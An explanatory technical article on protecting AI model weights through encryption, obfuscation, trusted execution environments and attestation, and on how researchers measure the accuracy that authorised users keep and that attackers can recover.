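# Encrypting or Obfuscating Model Weights: Effects on Accuracy and on Unauthorised Use

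## What does it mean to encrypt or obfuscate a model's weights?

A neural network's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Together with the architecture, which fixes the order of the arithmetic, they determine every output, so anyone with a copy of both can run the model. Encrypting or obfuscating the weights means transforming them in a way that is meant to let the model work for someone who holds a secret key or an approved device, but work badly or not at all for everyone else. Developers use this protection when they ship a model to phones, a customer's own servers or a rented data centre, where somebody else controls the machine. Its usefulness depends on how much accuracy authorised users keep and how much unauthorised users can get.

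### Weights, fine-tuning and public base models

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network happens in layers that multiply a list of inputs x by a table of weights W to give a list of outputs, y = xW. A layer with two inputs and two outputs has four weights. If the first row of W is (3, −1), the second row is (0.5, 2), and the input is (1, 2), then the first output is 1 × 3 + 2 × 0.5 = 4 and the second is 1 × (−1) + 2 × 2 = 3, so y = (4, 3). Changing a single weight from 3 to −3 changes the result to (−2, 3). A full network stacks many such layers, with a simple nonlinear step between them, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. According to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, the largest models at the time had hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights.

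Many owners start with a public base model, which anybody can download, and fine-tune it, meaning they continue its training on their own data for a narrower task. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides closed models into those that large companies train from scratch, such as GPT-5 and Claude, and those that developers adapt from open models, such as LLaMA or Mistral, using private data from healthcare, law or finance.

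Fine-tuning often changes the weights only a little. Suppose the small layer in the base model has rows (2.9, −1.1) and (0.6, 1.9). The same input then gives (4.1, 2.7), close to the fine-tuned answer. If each column is drawn as an arrow, the base layer's first column, (2.9, 0.6), points within about two degrees of the fine-tuned layer's first column, (3, 0.5). *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same similarity of direction in real fine-tuned models. An attacker who recognises the base model therefore already has an approximation of the secret fine-tuned weights.

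### Why owners protect weights

Weights have commercial value because training takes data, computing power and expert labour, and a competitor with a copy pays for none of it. Owners also want to control how their models are used, and a copied model runs outside their licence terms and any safeguards on their own service. Anthropic describes weights as "the essence of the AI's intelligence and capability" and has security controls against their theft as well as measures against misuse. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises a RAND report that identifies 38 distinct attack routes and considers attackers from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. An owner could keep the weights on its own servers and sell access over the internet, but some customers want to process sensitive data on machines they control. NVIDIA presents protected weights as a way to satisfy both owners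 and customers, and in May 2026 it announced a preview of Google's Gemini 3.0 on Dell servers for customers' own premises.

### Encryption, obfuscation and keys

Encryption transforms data with a secret key so that, under a stated assumption, nobody can learn anything useful without the key. A standard cipher such as AES would turn the four weights of the small layer into bytes that look random. An ordinary program has to decrypt those bytes before it can do the multiplication. Homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, avoids that step but requires much more computation. In 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for AI inference (running a trained model) at the scale and speed required.

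Obfuscation alters the weights so that they are hard to use or read, usually without a proof of security. For example, we can multiply the first column of the earlier small layer by 10 and the second by 0.5, then swap the two. The altered table has rows (−0.5, 30) and (1, 5), and the input (1, 2) now gives (1.5, 40). Someone who knows the secret swaps the outputs back to (40, 1.5), divides them by 10 and 0.5 respectively, and recovers (4, 3) exactly. Unlike a cipher, though, this transformation leaves traces of the original weights. The column (30, 5) is ten times as long as (3, 0.5) but points in the same direction, and the public base model contains a column that points in almost the same direction.

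*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a stronger disguise, which adds a table R of independent random numbers to the weights W, so that the exposed weights are W + R. For an input x, the output is then off by xR, which the holder of the secret subtracts. This gives exact results and strong security, but computing xR takes as much work as computing xW, so handing the multiplication to a faster machine saves nothing. Practical schemes therefore use only alterations that take little computation to correct: reordering columns, scaling them, or adding a mask that is mostly zeros or has a simple repeated structure. The regularity that makes these alterations easy to correct also gives an attacker a pattern to look for.

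Some obfuscation hides the original weights without restricting use. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a simple case in which the owner multiplies one layer's weights by a factor α and divides a later layer's weights by α. This changes the stored numbers but not the final output, provided there is no nonlinear step between the layers and the constant terms are adjusted to match. A thief can therefore still run the model without knowing the original weights. To restrict use as well, Song and colleagues split the correcting factor into two parts and keep one in the model and the other in the user's key.

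The word "key" has several meanings in this field. In encryption it means a short secret string, typically 32 bytes. In the swapped-and-scaled layer it means the order of the columns and the two scaling factors. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, use it for a list of weights that the owner has removed from the model and replaced with zeros, and they state that this is not a cryptographic key. In other schemes the key is a secret change to the inputs. An attacker with data can try to train replacements for missing weights, but training data does not help to guess a cipher key. Authors use "encryption" just as loosely. For example, *MirageNet* (2026) describes methods that encrypt weights "via obfuscation".

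### Trusted execution environments

Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk or crossing a network, but it does not protect the weights while a processor is multiplying with them. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) treats this as a third problem, protecting data in use. The usual solution is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose contents should stay unreadable even to the machine's owner. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list three properties of a TEE: the operating system cannot read its memory, debugging tools that could watch or alter the computation do not work inside it, and the hardware can sign a proof, called an attestation, that the TEE is running the expected code.

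Attestation lets an owner send a key to a remote machine. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a design in which the model provider ships encrypted weights to the customer. The customer's computer starts a protected virtual machine and presents its attestation to a key-release service, which sends the key only if the attestation passes. The weights become readable only in protected processor and GPU memory. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* outlines a similar arrangement for the company's own servers, in which a small trusted program decrypts the weights and passes them to the chips that do most of the computation.

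TEEs built into ordinary processors have little protected memory and run large models slowly, and Liu and colleagues note that mature GPU versions exist mainly on recent NVIDIA server hardware. Many designs for phones and personal computers therefore keep a small part of the work in the TEE and send the large multiplications to an unprotected GPU, which is why they need obfuscation. TEEs are also vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing or cache activity. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*, about a commercial service that relies on TEEs, lists these attacks among the remaining risks.

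### Four families of protection

The methods differ most usefully in where readable weights end up.

| Family | Who holds the secret | Where readable weights exist |
|---|---|---|
| Decrypting before use | The owner or a key service, which releases the key to an authorised user or device | In the memory of the machine that runs the model, or only in a TEE's protected memory |
| Computing on hidden weights | With obfuscation, a TEE on the device; with homomorphic encryption, whoever may decrypt the results | With obfuscation, inside the TEE; with homomorphic encryption, nowhere on the machine that does the computing |
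| Hiding part of the weights | A TEE or an authorised user, who keeps the missing part or the key to it | Most weights are readable in the file; the rest only in a TEE or in memory after unlocking |
| Training a lock into the model | The authorised user, for example as a secret change to the inputs | Everywhere, since the file contains ordinary weights |

When weights are decrypted before use, the authorised user runs exactly the weights that the owner encrypted. Their secrecy then depends on who can read them after decryption. Computing on hidden weights aims to avoid this exposure. In the version with a TEE and a GPU, the GPU multiplies the input by the obfuscated table, as in the example with the swapped columns, and the TEE corrects the answer before the next step.

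Hiding part of the weights can protect a model because a network can depend heavily on a small share of them. The owner encrypts, alters or removes that share and leaves the rest in the open, which saves work but gives an attacker most of a trained model. A lock added by training leaves all the weights present and readable, but the model gives poor answers unless the user supplies the right signal. *LymphNode* (2026) describes methods that build a disturbance into the weights during training so that the model treats authorised and unauthorised users differently.

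*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI models that run on phones, sorts the defences differently and includes watermarking among them. A watermark is an identifying mark that the owner places in the weights or in the model's responses to certain secret inputs. If a suspicious copy turns up, the owner can check it for the mark and use the mark as evidence of ownership, for example in a legal claim. Owners can combine watermarks with any of the four families, but watermarks do not make the model less accurate for an unauthorised user.

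### Attackers, from weakest to strongest

Whether a protected model counts as secure depends on what the attacker has. The weakest attacker in this literature has only a stolen file. Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who can copy and inspect the whole encrypted file but has no key. Taking the model file from an unprotected phone app requires little skill. Huang and colleagues describe tools that unpack an app and find the model by its file extension. If the owner has soundly encrypted every weight, this attacker gets only noise. If the owner has hidden only some weights or trained a lock into the model, the attacker can at least run the model and see how well it performs.

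The same file is more dangerous if the attacker also has training data, because they can continue training the model until it works again. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who can read all the locked weights, knows the architecture and can fine-tune with a limited amount of suitable data. Zhou and colleagues assume the attacker also has the public base model and a set of labelled examples, typically less than 1% of the size of the original training set, which the attacker collects by querying the working model.

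If a program decrypts a model's weights in ordinary memory, a device owner who can read that memory can copy them without having to repair anything. Huang and colleagues describe several tools that run a phone app, wait for it to load its model and copy the decrypted weights. A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents this, but anything it sends to an unprotected GPU remains visible. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the device owner records every obfuscated table that passes between the TEE and the GPU. Changing the secret from time to time should stop an attacker from learning it gradually, but it also gives the attacker new obfuscated versions of the same weights.

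An attacker who obtains the key can do whatever an authorised user can. The key might come from a hardware flaw, insecure software or a customer who passes it on. Most studies exclude this attacker. Zhu and colleagues trust the service that hands out keys, Wang and colleagues exclude attacks on the hardware that stores them, and Zhou and colleagues exclude side-channel attacks on the TEE. Song and colleagues consider an attacker who bypasses the software's permission check, but they assume that authorised users will not share their keys. These limits are reasonable for testing one component of a system, but they leave out one of the simplest ways a licence can fail, which is a paying customer sharing a working key.

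## How is the gap between authorised and unauthorised performance measured?

A thief who runs a locked model as it is gets a different accuracy from one who first retrains it on a few hundred examples. Papers often report only one of these figures, so a defence can look excellent on paper and still fail after a little retraining. Judging a defence requires several accuracies, all measured on the same test set.

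### The accuracies to compare

Authorised accuracy is the accuracy a user with the correct key or device gets from the protected model. Locked accuracy is the accuracy anyone gets by running the protected weights unmodified, without the key. Recovered accuracy is the accuracy an attacker reaches after working on those weights with a stated amount of data and computing power.

The lowest reference point for these figures is the chance level, the accuracy of guessing, which is 10% with ten equally common classes. When some classes are more common than others, a useless model can score higher by always giving the most common answer. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which presents an attack on obfuscated weights, reports two failed copies that scored 36.81% and 63.18% at spotting duplicate questions. The scores add up to 99.99%, which suggests that one copy always answered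 "duplicate" and the other never did, so 63% on that test set is no better than always giving the same answer.

The black-box reference is the accuracy an attacker reaches with the same data and queries but without the protected weights. Typically the attacker fine-tunes the public base model on a few examples that the protected model has labelled. Protecting the weights cannot prevent this attack, since it also works against a model that never leaves its owner's server. The white-box ceiling is the accuracy an attacker reaches with the unprotected weights. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) uses the original model's accuracy as this ceiling. Zhou and colleagues first fine-tune the unprotected model on the attacker's small data set, so their ceiling can differ slightly from the original accuracy.

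In an invented example, a ten-class image model is 91% accurate before protection and 91% accurate for authorised users afterwards. The chance level is 10%, the locked accuracy 12%, the black-box reference 62%, the recovered accuracy 88% and the white-box ceiling 91%.

| Measure | Formula | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Utility loss | original − authorised | 91 − 91 = 0 points |
| Locked gap | authorised − locked | 91 − 12 = 79 points |
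| Ratio to the black-box reference | recovered / black-box | 88 / 62 ≈ 1.42 |
| Share of the gap recovered | (recovered − black-box) / (white-box − black-box) | 26 / 29 ≈ 90% |

The locked gap of 79 points measures protection against casual copying, where someone without the key barely beats guessing. It does not measure protection against an attacker who has data and works on the weights. That attacker ends up only three points short of the original model. The weights could add at most 29 points to what this attacker could achieve without them, and the attacker has gained 26 of those.

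A low score from a clumsy attack can be mistaken for either kind of protection. Wang, Dong and colleagues include results for an attacker who starts training from the scrambled weights without first trying to unscramble them. For an image model on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, this attacker reached between 1% and 5% accuracy, depending on the defence. These are recovered accuracies, not locked ones, and no informed thief would choose this attack, because starting from the public base model instead gave 44%.

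### How much depends on the black-box reference

Zhang and colleagues divide recovered accuracy by the black-box reference, as do both Wang, Dong and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues. A ratio of 1 means the attacker gained nothing from the weights. The largest possible ratio depends on the reference. It is 91/62, or about 1.47, in the invented example, but would be about 3 with a reference of 30%.

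This makes ratios from different papers hard to compare. Two of the papers report attacks on the same type of image model on CIFAR-100, protected by the same weight-reordering scheme. Wang, Dong and colleagues recovered an accuracy of 89.89%, and Zhou and colleagues 90.26%. But their black-box references were 44.08% and 68.44%, so the ratios are 2.04 and 1.32, and the slightly more successful attack has a much lower ratio. The shares of the gap recovered, about 94% and 99%, are a fairer comparison.

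The share of the gap recovered also depends on how hard the researchers tried to make the black-box attack work. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) copied a model trained on CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, using its answers to 250 queries. Ordinary training on those answers gave 53.35% accuracy, and MixMatch, which also learns from unlabelled images, gave 87.98%, compared with 95.75% for the original. If an attack on the protected weights reached 90% accuracy, it would have recovered 86% of the gap measured against ordinary training, but only 26% measured against MixMatch.

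A weak black-box reference exaggerates the value of the stolen weights. Zhang and colleagues report a black-box accuracy of 19.88% for one CIFAR-10 model, although their attacker started from a public model and could label up to 1% of the training data. Jagielski and colleagues got more than twice that accuracy with 250 labels and ordinary training. The two results are not directly comparable, because Jagielski and colleagues' queries returned a probability for every class, while Zhang and colleagues' returned only the top label. Still, the unprotected models in *No Privacy Left Outside* score on average about 4.3 times the black-box reference, probably in part because the reference attack was weak.

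Averages can hide successful attacks. Zhou and colleagues tested their new obfuscation method on nine combinations of model and task. The ratio of the attacker's accuracy to the reference averaged 1.00 but ranged from 0.78 to 1.31. The highest ratio came from a task of judging whether a text is positive or negative, where the weights helped the attacker reach 66.94% against a reference of 51.17%. Where the ratio was below 1, the attacker would have done better to ignore the weights. Any attacker can do that, so a ratio below 1 should count as 1, which raises the average to about 1.06.

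Some researchers use a lower reference point. *Partially Oblivious Neural Network Inference* (Rizomiliotis, Diou and colleagues, 2022) defines the attacker's advantage as the accuracy reached when some weights are exposed minus the accuracy reached when all are encrypted. It assumes the attacker has too little data to train anything, so the accuracy with all weights encrypted is roughly the chance level. This measure suits a thief who has only the model file. If the thief could also fine-tune a public model, the measured advantage would include accuracy the thief could have reached without the exposed weights.

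Under their definition, a model is "λ-secure" if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power can gain an advantage above λ. The experiments, however, try only four simple ways of filling in the hidden weights, such as setting them to zero or drawing them from a bell curve. λ must be at least as large as the best advantage among the four, but it could be larger because a cleverer attacker might do better.

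### Accuracy below chance

For a two-class task, the safest locked accuracy is 50%, rather than the lowest possible. If a locked model is right 5% of the time, anyone who flips its answers has a model that is right 95% of the time, so the locked weights still contain nearly everything the original model learned. An owner should therefore worry about a large departure from 50% in either direction. A small departure is no use to a thief. One scrambled model in Zhou and colleagues' tests scored 46%, and flipping its answers would give only 54%.

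With more classes, how much accuracy an attacker can recover depends on the pattern of the mistakes. Suppose a ten-class model always calls cats dogs, dogs ships, ships frogs, and so on. Its accuracy is zero, but an attacker with one labelled picture of each class can work out which label stands for which class and fully restore the model. If the mistakes are instead scattered at random over the nine wrong classes, the attacker learns only that the given answer is wrong, and guessing among the other nine gives 11% accuracy. Locked accuracy is near zero in both cases, but researchers can distinguish them by publishing the full table of true classes against predicted ones, or by reporting the best accuracy that relabelling the outputs can achieve.

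### When does an attack count as successful?

Some authors turn recovered accuracy into a yes-or-no result. Zhou and colleagues count an attack as successful if

recovered accuracy ≥ original accuracy − δ

where δ is the shortfall they are willing to overlook, five percentage points in their classification tests. In the invented example the attacker needs 86% and succeeds with 88%. With 85% the attack would officially fail, although the attacker would still have recovered 79% of the gap.

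On easy tasks, an attacker can pass the threshold without using the protected weights. Jagielski and colleagues also copied a model that reads house numbers in photographs. The original was 97.36% accurate, and a copy trained using MixMatch with 250 queries reached 95.82%. With a δ of five points, this counts as a successful theft however well the weights are protected, so the test can't show whether the protection works. A paper that uses δ should show that its black-box reference falls well short of the threshold.

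Zhang and colleagues instead require the attacker's result to stay within a margin Δ of the black-box reference, and look for the configuration with the least overhead that achieves this. The two tests can give different results. If the attacker in the invented example recovered only 80%, the theft would fail by Zhou and colleagues' standard because the copy is 11 points worse than the original, but the copy would still be 18 points better than one made without the weights. An owner worried about a rival selling an equally good product might accept that, but an owner who wants the weights to be useless to a thief would not.

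### Measures other than accuracy

Accuracy compares a copy's answers with the correct ones. Agreement, which many papers call fidelity, compares the copy's answers with the original model's, including its mistakes. The difference matters when the copy is used for a further attack, such as finding inputs that fool the original. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) uses the same distinction and adds the strictest goal, functional equivalence, in which the copy matches the original on every possible input. Nobody can check this directly for large models. Jagielski and colleagues show that deciding whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard in general, even when both sets of weights are known.

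Agreement figures look more impressive than they are. Two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of inputs, however different they are inside, and a copy that is always right would agree with a 90%-accurate original exactly 90% of the time. Agreement also has a practical ceiling. When Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly retrained a clothing classifier with about 90% accuracy, using the same data but different random choices, the copies matched the original on about 93.4% of test images. Keeping the random choices the same raised this only to 93.7%, because of small variations in how the hardware does arithmetic. A stolen copy with 93% agreement is therefore about as close as retraining can get. Agreement also depends on the inputs, and fell to about 60% on images of random noise.

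Language models need a different measure, because a prompt can have many acceptable continuations. Perplexity starts from the probability p that the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next in a test text:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026) report that *LoREnc*, which locks a model by removing the most influential part of each table of weights, raised perplexity by 120 for GPT-2 and by 8,793 for Llama 3. This does not make Llama 3 seventy times better protected, because the locked GPT-2 already produces only a repeated "a" and a quotation mark, and its output could hardly get worse. A few confident errors can also inflate perplexity. A model that gives the right token a probability of one half nine times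 out of ten, and a probability of 10⁻³⁰ the tenth time, has a perplexity of about 1,870 but would still be quite useful to a thief.

For image generators, Ahn and colleagues use two scores. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its text prompt, and locking cut it from 0.267 to 0.118. Unlike accuracy, it has no obvious chance level, so a reader cannot tell how bad 0.118 is without knowing what unrelated pictures score. The other score, LPIPS, estimates how different two pictures look to a person. It works well for utility loss, since an authorised user should get the same picture as before, and here the difference was 0.000. It is less informative about a thief's copy, because a copy that draws a different but equally good picture gets a high LPIPS score even though it is just as useful to the thief.

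Researchers also measure the distance between the recovered weights and the original ones. Ahn and colleagues average the squared differences on a logarithmic scale and treat a larger distance as better protection. But a copy can be far from the original by this measure and still behave identically, because some changes to the weights do not affect the outputs. Song and colleagues' rescaling is one such change, and reordering the neurons in a layer is another, as Jagielski and colleagues point out.

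A small distance between weights can be just as misleading. In *Game of Arrows*, the columns of the fine-tuned models have an average cosine distance of 0.0006 from those of the public base models, while unrelated columns are about 1 apart. The public and secret models are nearly identical by this measure, yet an attacker who fine-tunes the public image model with the permitted data reaches only 44% on CIFAR-100, against 93% for the original fine-tuned model. Weight distance helps identify which part of an obfuscation an attack has undone, but the copy has to be run to measure its performance.

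### What a result must state

A defence can look strong or weak depending on the knowledge and resources researchers give the attacker. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a set of guidelines for studies of model stealing, recommends setting both before the experiments start. For protected weights, a comparable result needs at least the following:

- The data budget, meaning how many examples the attacker has, how many carry labels, and whether any also appear in the original model's training or test data. Unlabelled examples count, as MixMatch shows. Results at several budgets are better than one, because an attack that fails with 100 examples may succeed with 10,000.
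- The total number of queries and what each one returns. A full list of probabilities tells an attacker more than a single label does. Zhang and colleagues checked 24 phone apps by hand and found that all of them returned only the label, which makes that the realistic assumption for such apps. If the owner changes the obfuscation from time to time, the paper should also state how many versions the attacker sees.
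- The computing that the attacker used, and whether the black-box attacker had the same amount. Ahn and colleagues measured their fine-tuning attacks after a single pass through the data, and a patient thief would not necessarily stop there.
- Whether the attacker has the public base model and knows the architecture. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) reports that a copy trained from scratch does better against an original that was also trained from scratch than against one that started from public weights.
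- The number of random runs and the spread between them. In one of Rizomiliotis and colleagues' CIFAR-10 settings the attacker's average advantage over ten runs was 33.3 points, with a standard deviation of 11.2, so a single run could easily have shown 22 or 44. Zhou and colleagues' main comparison of defences uses one run per setting. The size of the test set adds its own error: with 1,000 test examples, an accuracy of 88% has a standard error of about one point.
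- Whether the attack was adapted to the defence. Wang, Dong and colleagues tested their own defence, ArrowCloak, with an attack they had designed against older schemes, and it recovered 55% on CIFAR-100. Zhou and colleagues then built an attack that could deal with ArrowCloak's extra mask, and it recovered 90% on the same type of model and the same images. They tested their own replacement for ArrowCloak with that attack unchanged, and for this reason they do not claim that it is secure in general.

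## What happens when the weights are decrypted before use?

Decrypting the weights before use gives an authorised user the original model with its original accuracy. Whether anyone else can use that model depends on who can get the key or read the computer's memory.

### Encrypting the file

A standard cipher encrypts a weight file as a string of bits, regardless of what the bits represent. AES-GCM, a common form of the AES cipher, uses the key and a number that the owner never reuses to generate a second string of bits that looks random. Wherever the second string has a 1, the cipher flips the corresponding bit of the file. If eight bits of a weight are 10110010 and the random-looking bits are 01101100, the encrypted file contains 11011110. Flipping the same bits again restores 10110010 exactly. AES-GCM also stores a short check value, called a tag, for each piece of encrypted data. If the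 file has changed or the key is wrong, the tag does not match and the software reports an error instead of loading a damaged model.

Owners usually encrypt the weights with one key and then encrypt, or "wrap", that key with a second one, the master key. They can store the wrapped key in the weight file because it is useless without the master key, so they only have to deliver the master key to grant access.

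CryptoTensors, a file format designed by Zhu and colleagues, does this separately for each tensor, or table of weights. It extends Safetensors, a popular format for open models, in which a header lists the name, shape and position of each tensor and the weights follow. CryptoTensors leaves the header readable so that existing software can still find each tensor. A thief can therefore learn the model's architecture and perhaps recognise the public base model, but cannot read the weights. The header also holds the wrapped keys, the owner's rules about who may decrypt, and a digital signature that exposes any change to those rules. These additions take up about 0.25 KB per tensor, or 178 KB for Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights in 707 tensors.

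Loading an encrypted model takes four steps:

1. The loading program reads the header, fetches the signing key and checks the signature.
2. It checks the owner's local rules, which may require a particular device.
3. If a remote service holds the master key, the program sends it the header and evidence about the machine. The service checks both and returns the master key.
4. When the model first needs a tensor, the program unwraps that tensor's key, decrypts the tensor and keeps the readable copy in memory.

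Zhu and colleagues timed this on six Qwen3 models. For the largest, Qwen3-32B, encryption lengthened loading from 7.6 to 111.9 seconds in vLLM, a program for serving language models, and from 21.2 to 107.7 seconds in Hugging Face's Transformers library. After loading, the model ran at nearly the same speed in vLLM, with 42.9 tokens per second compared with 43.1 without encryption. They report no accuracy test, but the tags confirm that the decrypted bits match the originals.

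Very little of the extra loading time comes from the cipher. For one tensor of about 300 MB, decryption took 0.055 of the 0.41 seconds, and the program spent the rest copying and converting data, which better software could reduce. The comparison probably also exaggerates the delay users would notice. Zhu and colleagues kept their files on an ordinary hard disk, which would need several minutes to read a model of roughly 60 GB. The unencrypted model loaded in 7.6 seconds, so the file was probably already in memory from an earlier run.

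### Where the readable weights end up

CryptoTensors works well against a thief who has only the encrypted file, since that thief can do no better than the black-box reference. But it runs as ordinary software, so the decrypted tensors are held in ordinary memory. A paying customer who controls the machine can copy them from there, as attackers already do with phone apps.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) keeps the decrypted weights in protected memory. Large models also need a GPU or another accelerator, so the protection has to extend to that chip. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to do this with accelerators that have their own TEE. In one, only the accelerator can obtain the key, and the main processor passes along encrypted data that it cannot read. In the other, a TEE on the main processor decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the accelerator. If the accelerator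 has no TEE, the system can reserve it for the protected program, but the weights are then sent to it unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this arrangement is not fully secure.

### Attestation and the release of the key

Attestation is the hardware's signed proof of what a TEE is running. As the software loads, the hardware computes a short fingerprint of it, called a measurement, which changes if even one byte of the software changes. The hardware then signs the measurement with a secret key that the manufacturer has certified.

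The Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that the confidential computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026, uses this evidence to check licences. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique says it is meant to protect "the model from the customer". Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, and Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, which Siddique wrote, explain how it works. The manifest is a signed document that identifies the weights and lists the measurements of approved software. When a customer's TEE requests access, a key-release service called the broker replies with a random, single-use challenge. The TEE creates a temporary public and private key pair. The hardware then signs a statement containing the challenge, the measurement and the temporary public key.

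The broker checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that nobody has revoked the certificate, and that the measurement is on the approved list. If all three checks pass, it encrypts the weight key with the temporary public key. The challenge stops an attacker from reusing an old statement. An attacker who forwards another TEE's valid statement can't read the weight key either, because only the TEE that made the statement can decrypt the reply.

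In Siddique's demonstration, the broker releases the key for a request with an approved measurement and refuses a request with a different one. All 91 such checks in the standard's public test suite pass. However, the tests use synthetic evidence rather than signatures from real chips and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. They show that the broker's logic follows the specification but provide no evidence that the hardware keeps the weights secret. OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers at Azure and Google Cloud.

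Attestation shows which software is running but not whether it is safe. If the approved program has a function that exports the weights, the broker will still send it the key. The standard also requires the customer's TEE to renew its permission at intervals, and to stop serving the model and wipe the key if permission lapses. The owner can therefore end a licence, provided the program does erase its memory, but cannot recall weights that someone has already copied.

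### What a cloud deployment requires

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the operating system, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. The small program inside the TEE must therefore be trustworthy by itself. They recommend that the model owner, the cloud company and the customer all be able to inspect its source code. The parties also need to know that the running program came from that code. The most direct way to establish this is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the source separately and gets an identical file. The TEE must never receive the decryption key while in debug mode, because that mode would let an outsider watch the program run.

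The location of the key service matters as much as the TEE itself. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three choices:

- **The cloud company's own key service.** This is the easiest to set up, and it often has built-in support for checking attestations. But anyone who takes over the model owner's administrator account can edit the access rules and decrypt the weights without touching the TEE. The cloud company could do the same.
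- **A service on the model owner's machines.** This removes the cloud company's control over the rules. The owner then has to build a secure key service, check attestations correctly and protect a connection that may cross the internet.
- **A service inside the TEE.** The key never leaves protected memory, but the service is hard to build because some TEEs have no permanent storage. RAND's recommendations for models with dangerous capabilities effectively require this option.

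Owners also have to withdraw approval from old software. If an owner replaces a flawed version of the protected program but leaves the old version on the approved list, an attacker can start a genuine copy of it, let it collect the key and then exploit the flaw. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. They also point out that none of these measures protects an unencrypted backup.

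### How much slower is a confidential GPU?

Measurements of confidential GPUs range from almost no slowdown to a loss of more than a third of their speed. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) tested NVIDIA's H100 and Intel processors in *Confidential LLM Inference*. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) rented an H100 machine from Google Cloud for *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. TDX is Intel's technology for running a whole virtual machine inside a TEE. Asad and Grunseid (2026) used a server with eight of the newer B200 chips for *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

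| Hardware | Model and workload | Loss of throughput (tokens per second) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Llama 2 7B, various batch and input sizes | 4–8% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15.0% | Wang, Waqas and Smith |
| One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17.5% | Wang, Waqas and Smith |
| One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B, 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
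| One B200, modified software | Qwen2.5-72B, ten combinations of input and output length | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four B200s, modified software | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests at once, 2,048 output tokens each | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, modified software | The same model and number of requests, 256 output tokens each | 14.4% | Asad and Grunseid |

Wang, Waqas and Smith themselves report speed losses of 17.7% and 21.1% for their two models, because they divide the loss by the speed in confidential mode instead of the normal speed. The first token of a reply also took 21.8% longer to arrive with Mistral-7B and 27.8% longer with Qwen3-30B-A3B.

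Asad and Grunseid traced the slowdown to communication. The GPU does its arithmetic at nearly full speed, but each instruction from the main processor takes about 12 microseconds longer to reach it because the two chips encrypt the channel between them. In one test with Qwen3.5-9B, the software sent about 185 instructions for each step of text generation. This added roughly 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5, and throughput fell by a third. Software that bundles the instructions avoids most of this delay. With several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them adds a further delay, which is greatest while the model reads the prompt. This slows short answers proportionally more than long ones, because the delay is spread over less generated text.

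The best figures come from tuned software, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this market. For a single H100, Wang, Waqas and Smith recommend reserving 15–25% extra capacity at first, then testing with the real workload.

Confidential mode blocks one method of sharing data between GPUs, so some programs switch to another. If the new method adds numbers in a different order, rounding could change the last digits of some results. The weights remain identical, so this should affect accuracy no more than ordinary variation between machines does.

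A GPU is not always necessary. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 entirely on Intel processors and found that throughput fell by less than 10% when the model fitted on one processor. The loss under TDX rose to 12–24% across two processors, partly because the hardware encrypts data passing between them.

### Protecting a model on a phone

Most phones contain a TEE called TrustZone, which usually runs small programs for tasks such as storing keys. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TZ-LLM*, adapted it to hold a whole language model. A Llama-3-8B model with 8-bit weights takes up about 8 GB, and phones have much less memory than servers, so permanently reserving enough protected memory would leave too little for everything else. A simple design instead loads the model afresh for each request, which adds 11.6 seconds before the first token. That design also runs only on the main processor,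 which took 164 seconds to read a 512-token prompt.

TZ-LLM shortens the wait by fetching and decrypting the weights for later layers of the network while the chip computes an earlier one. It also lets the TEE and ordinary apps take turns using the neural processing unit (NPU), a chip designed for neural-network arithmetic. A small driver inside the TEE handles the protected jobs, and the large ordinary driver stays outside.

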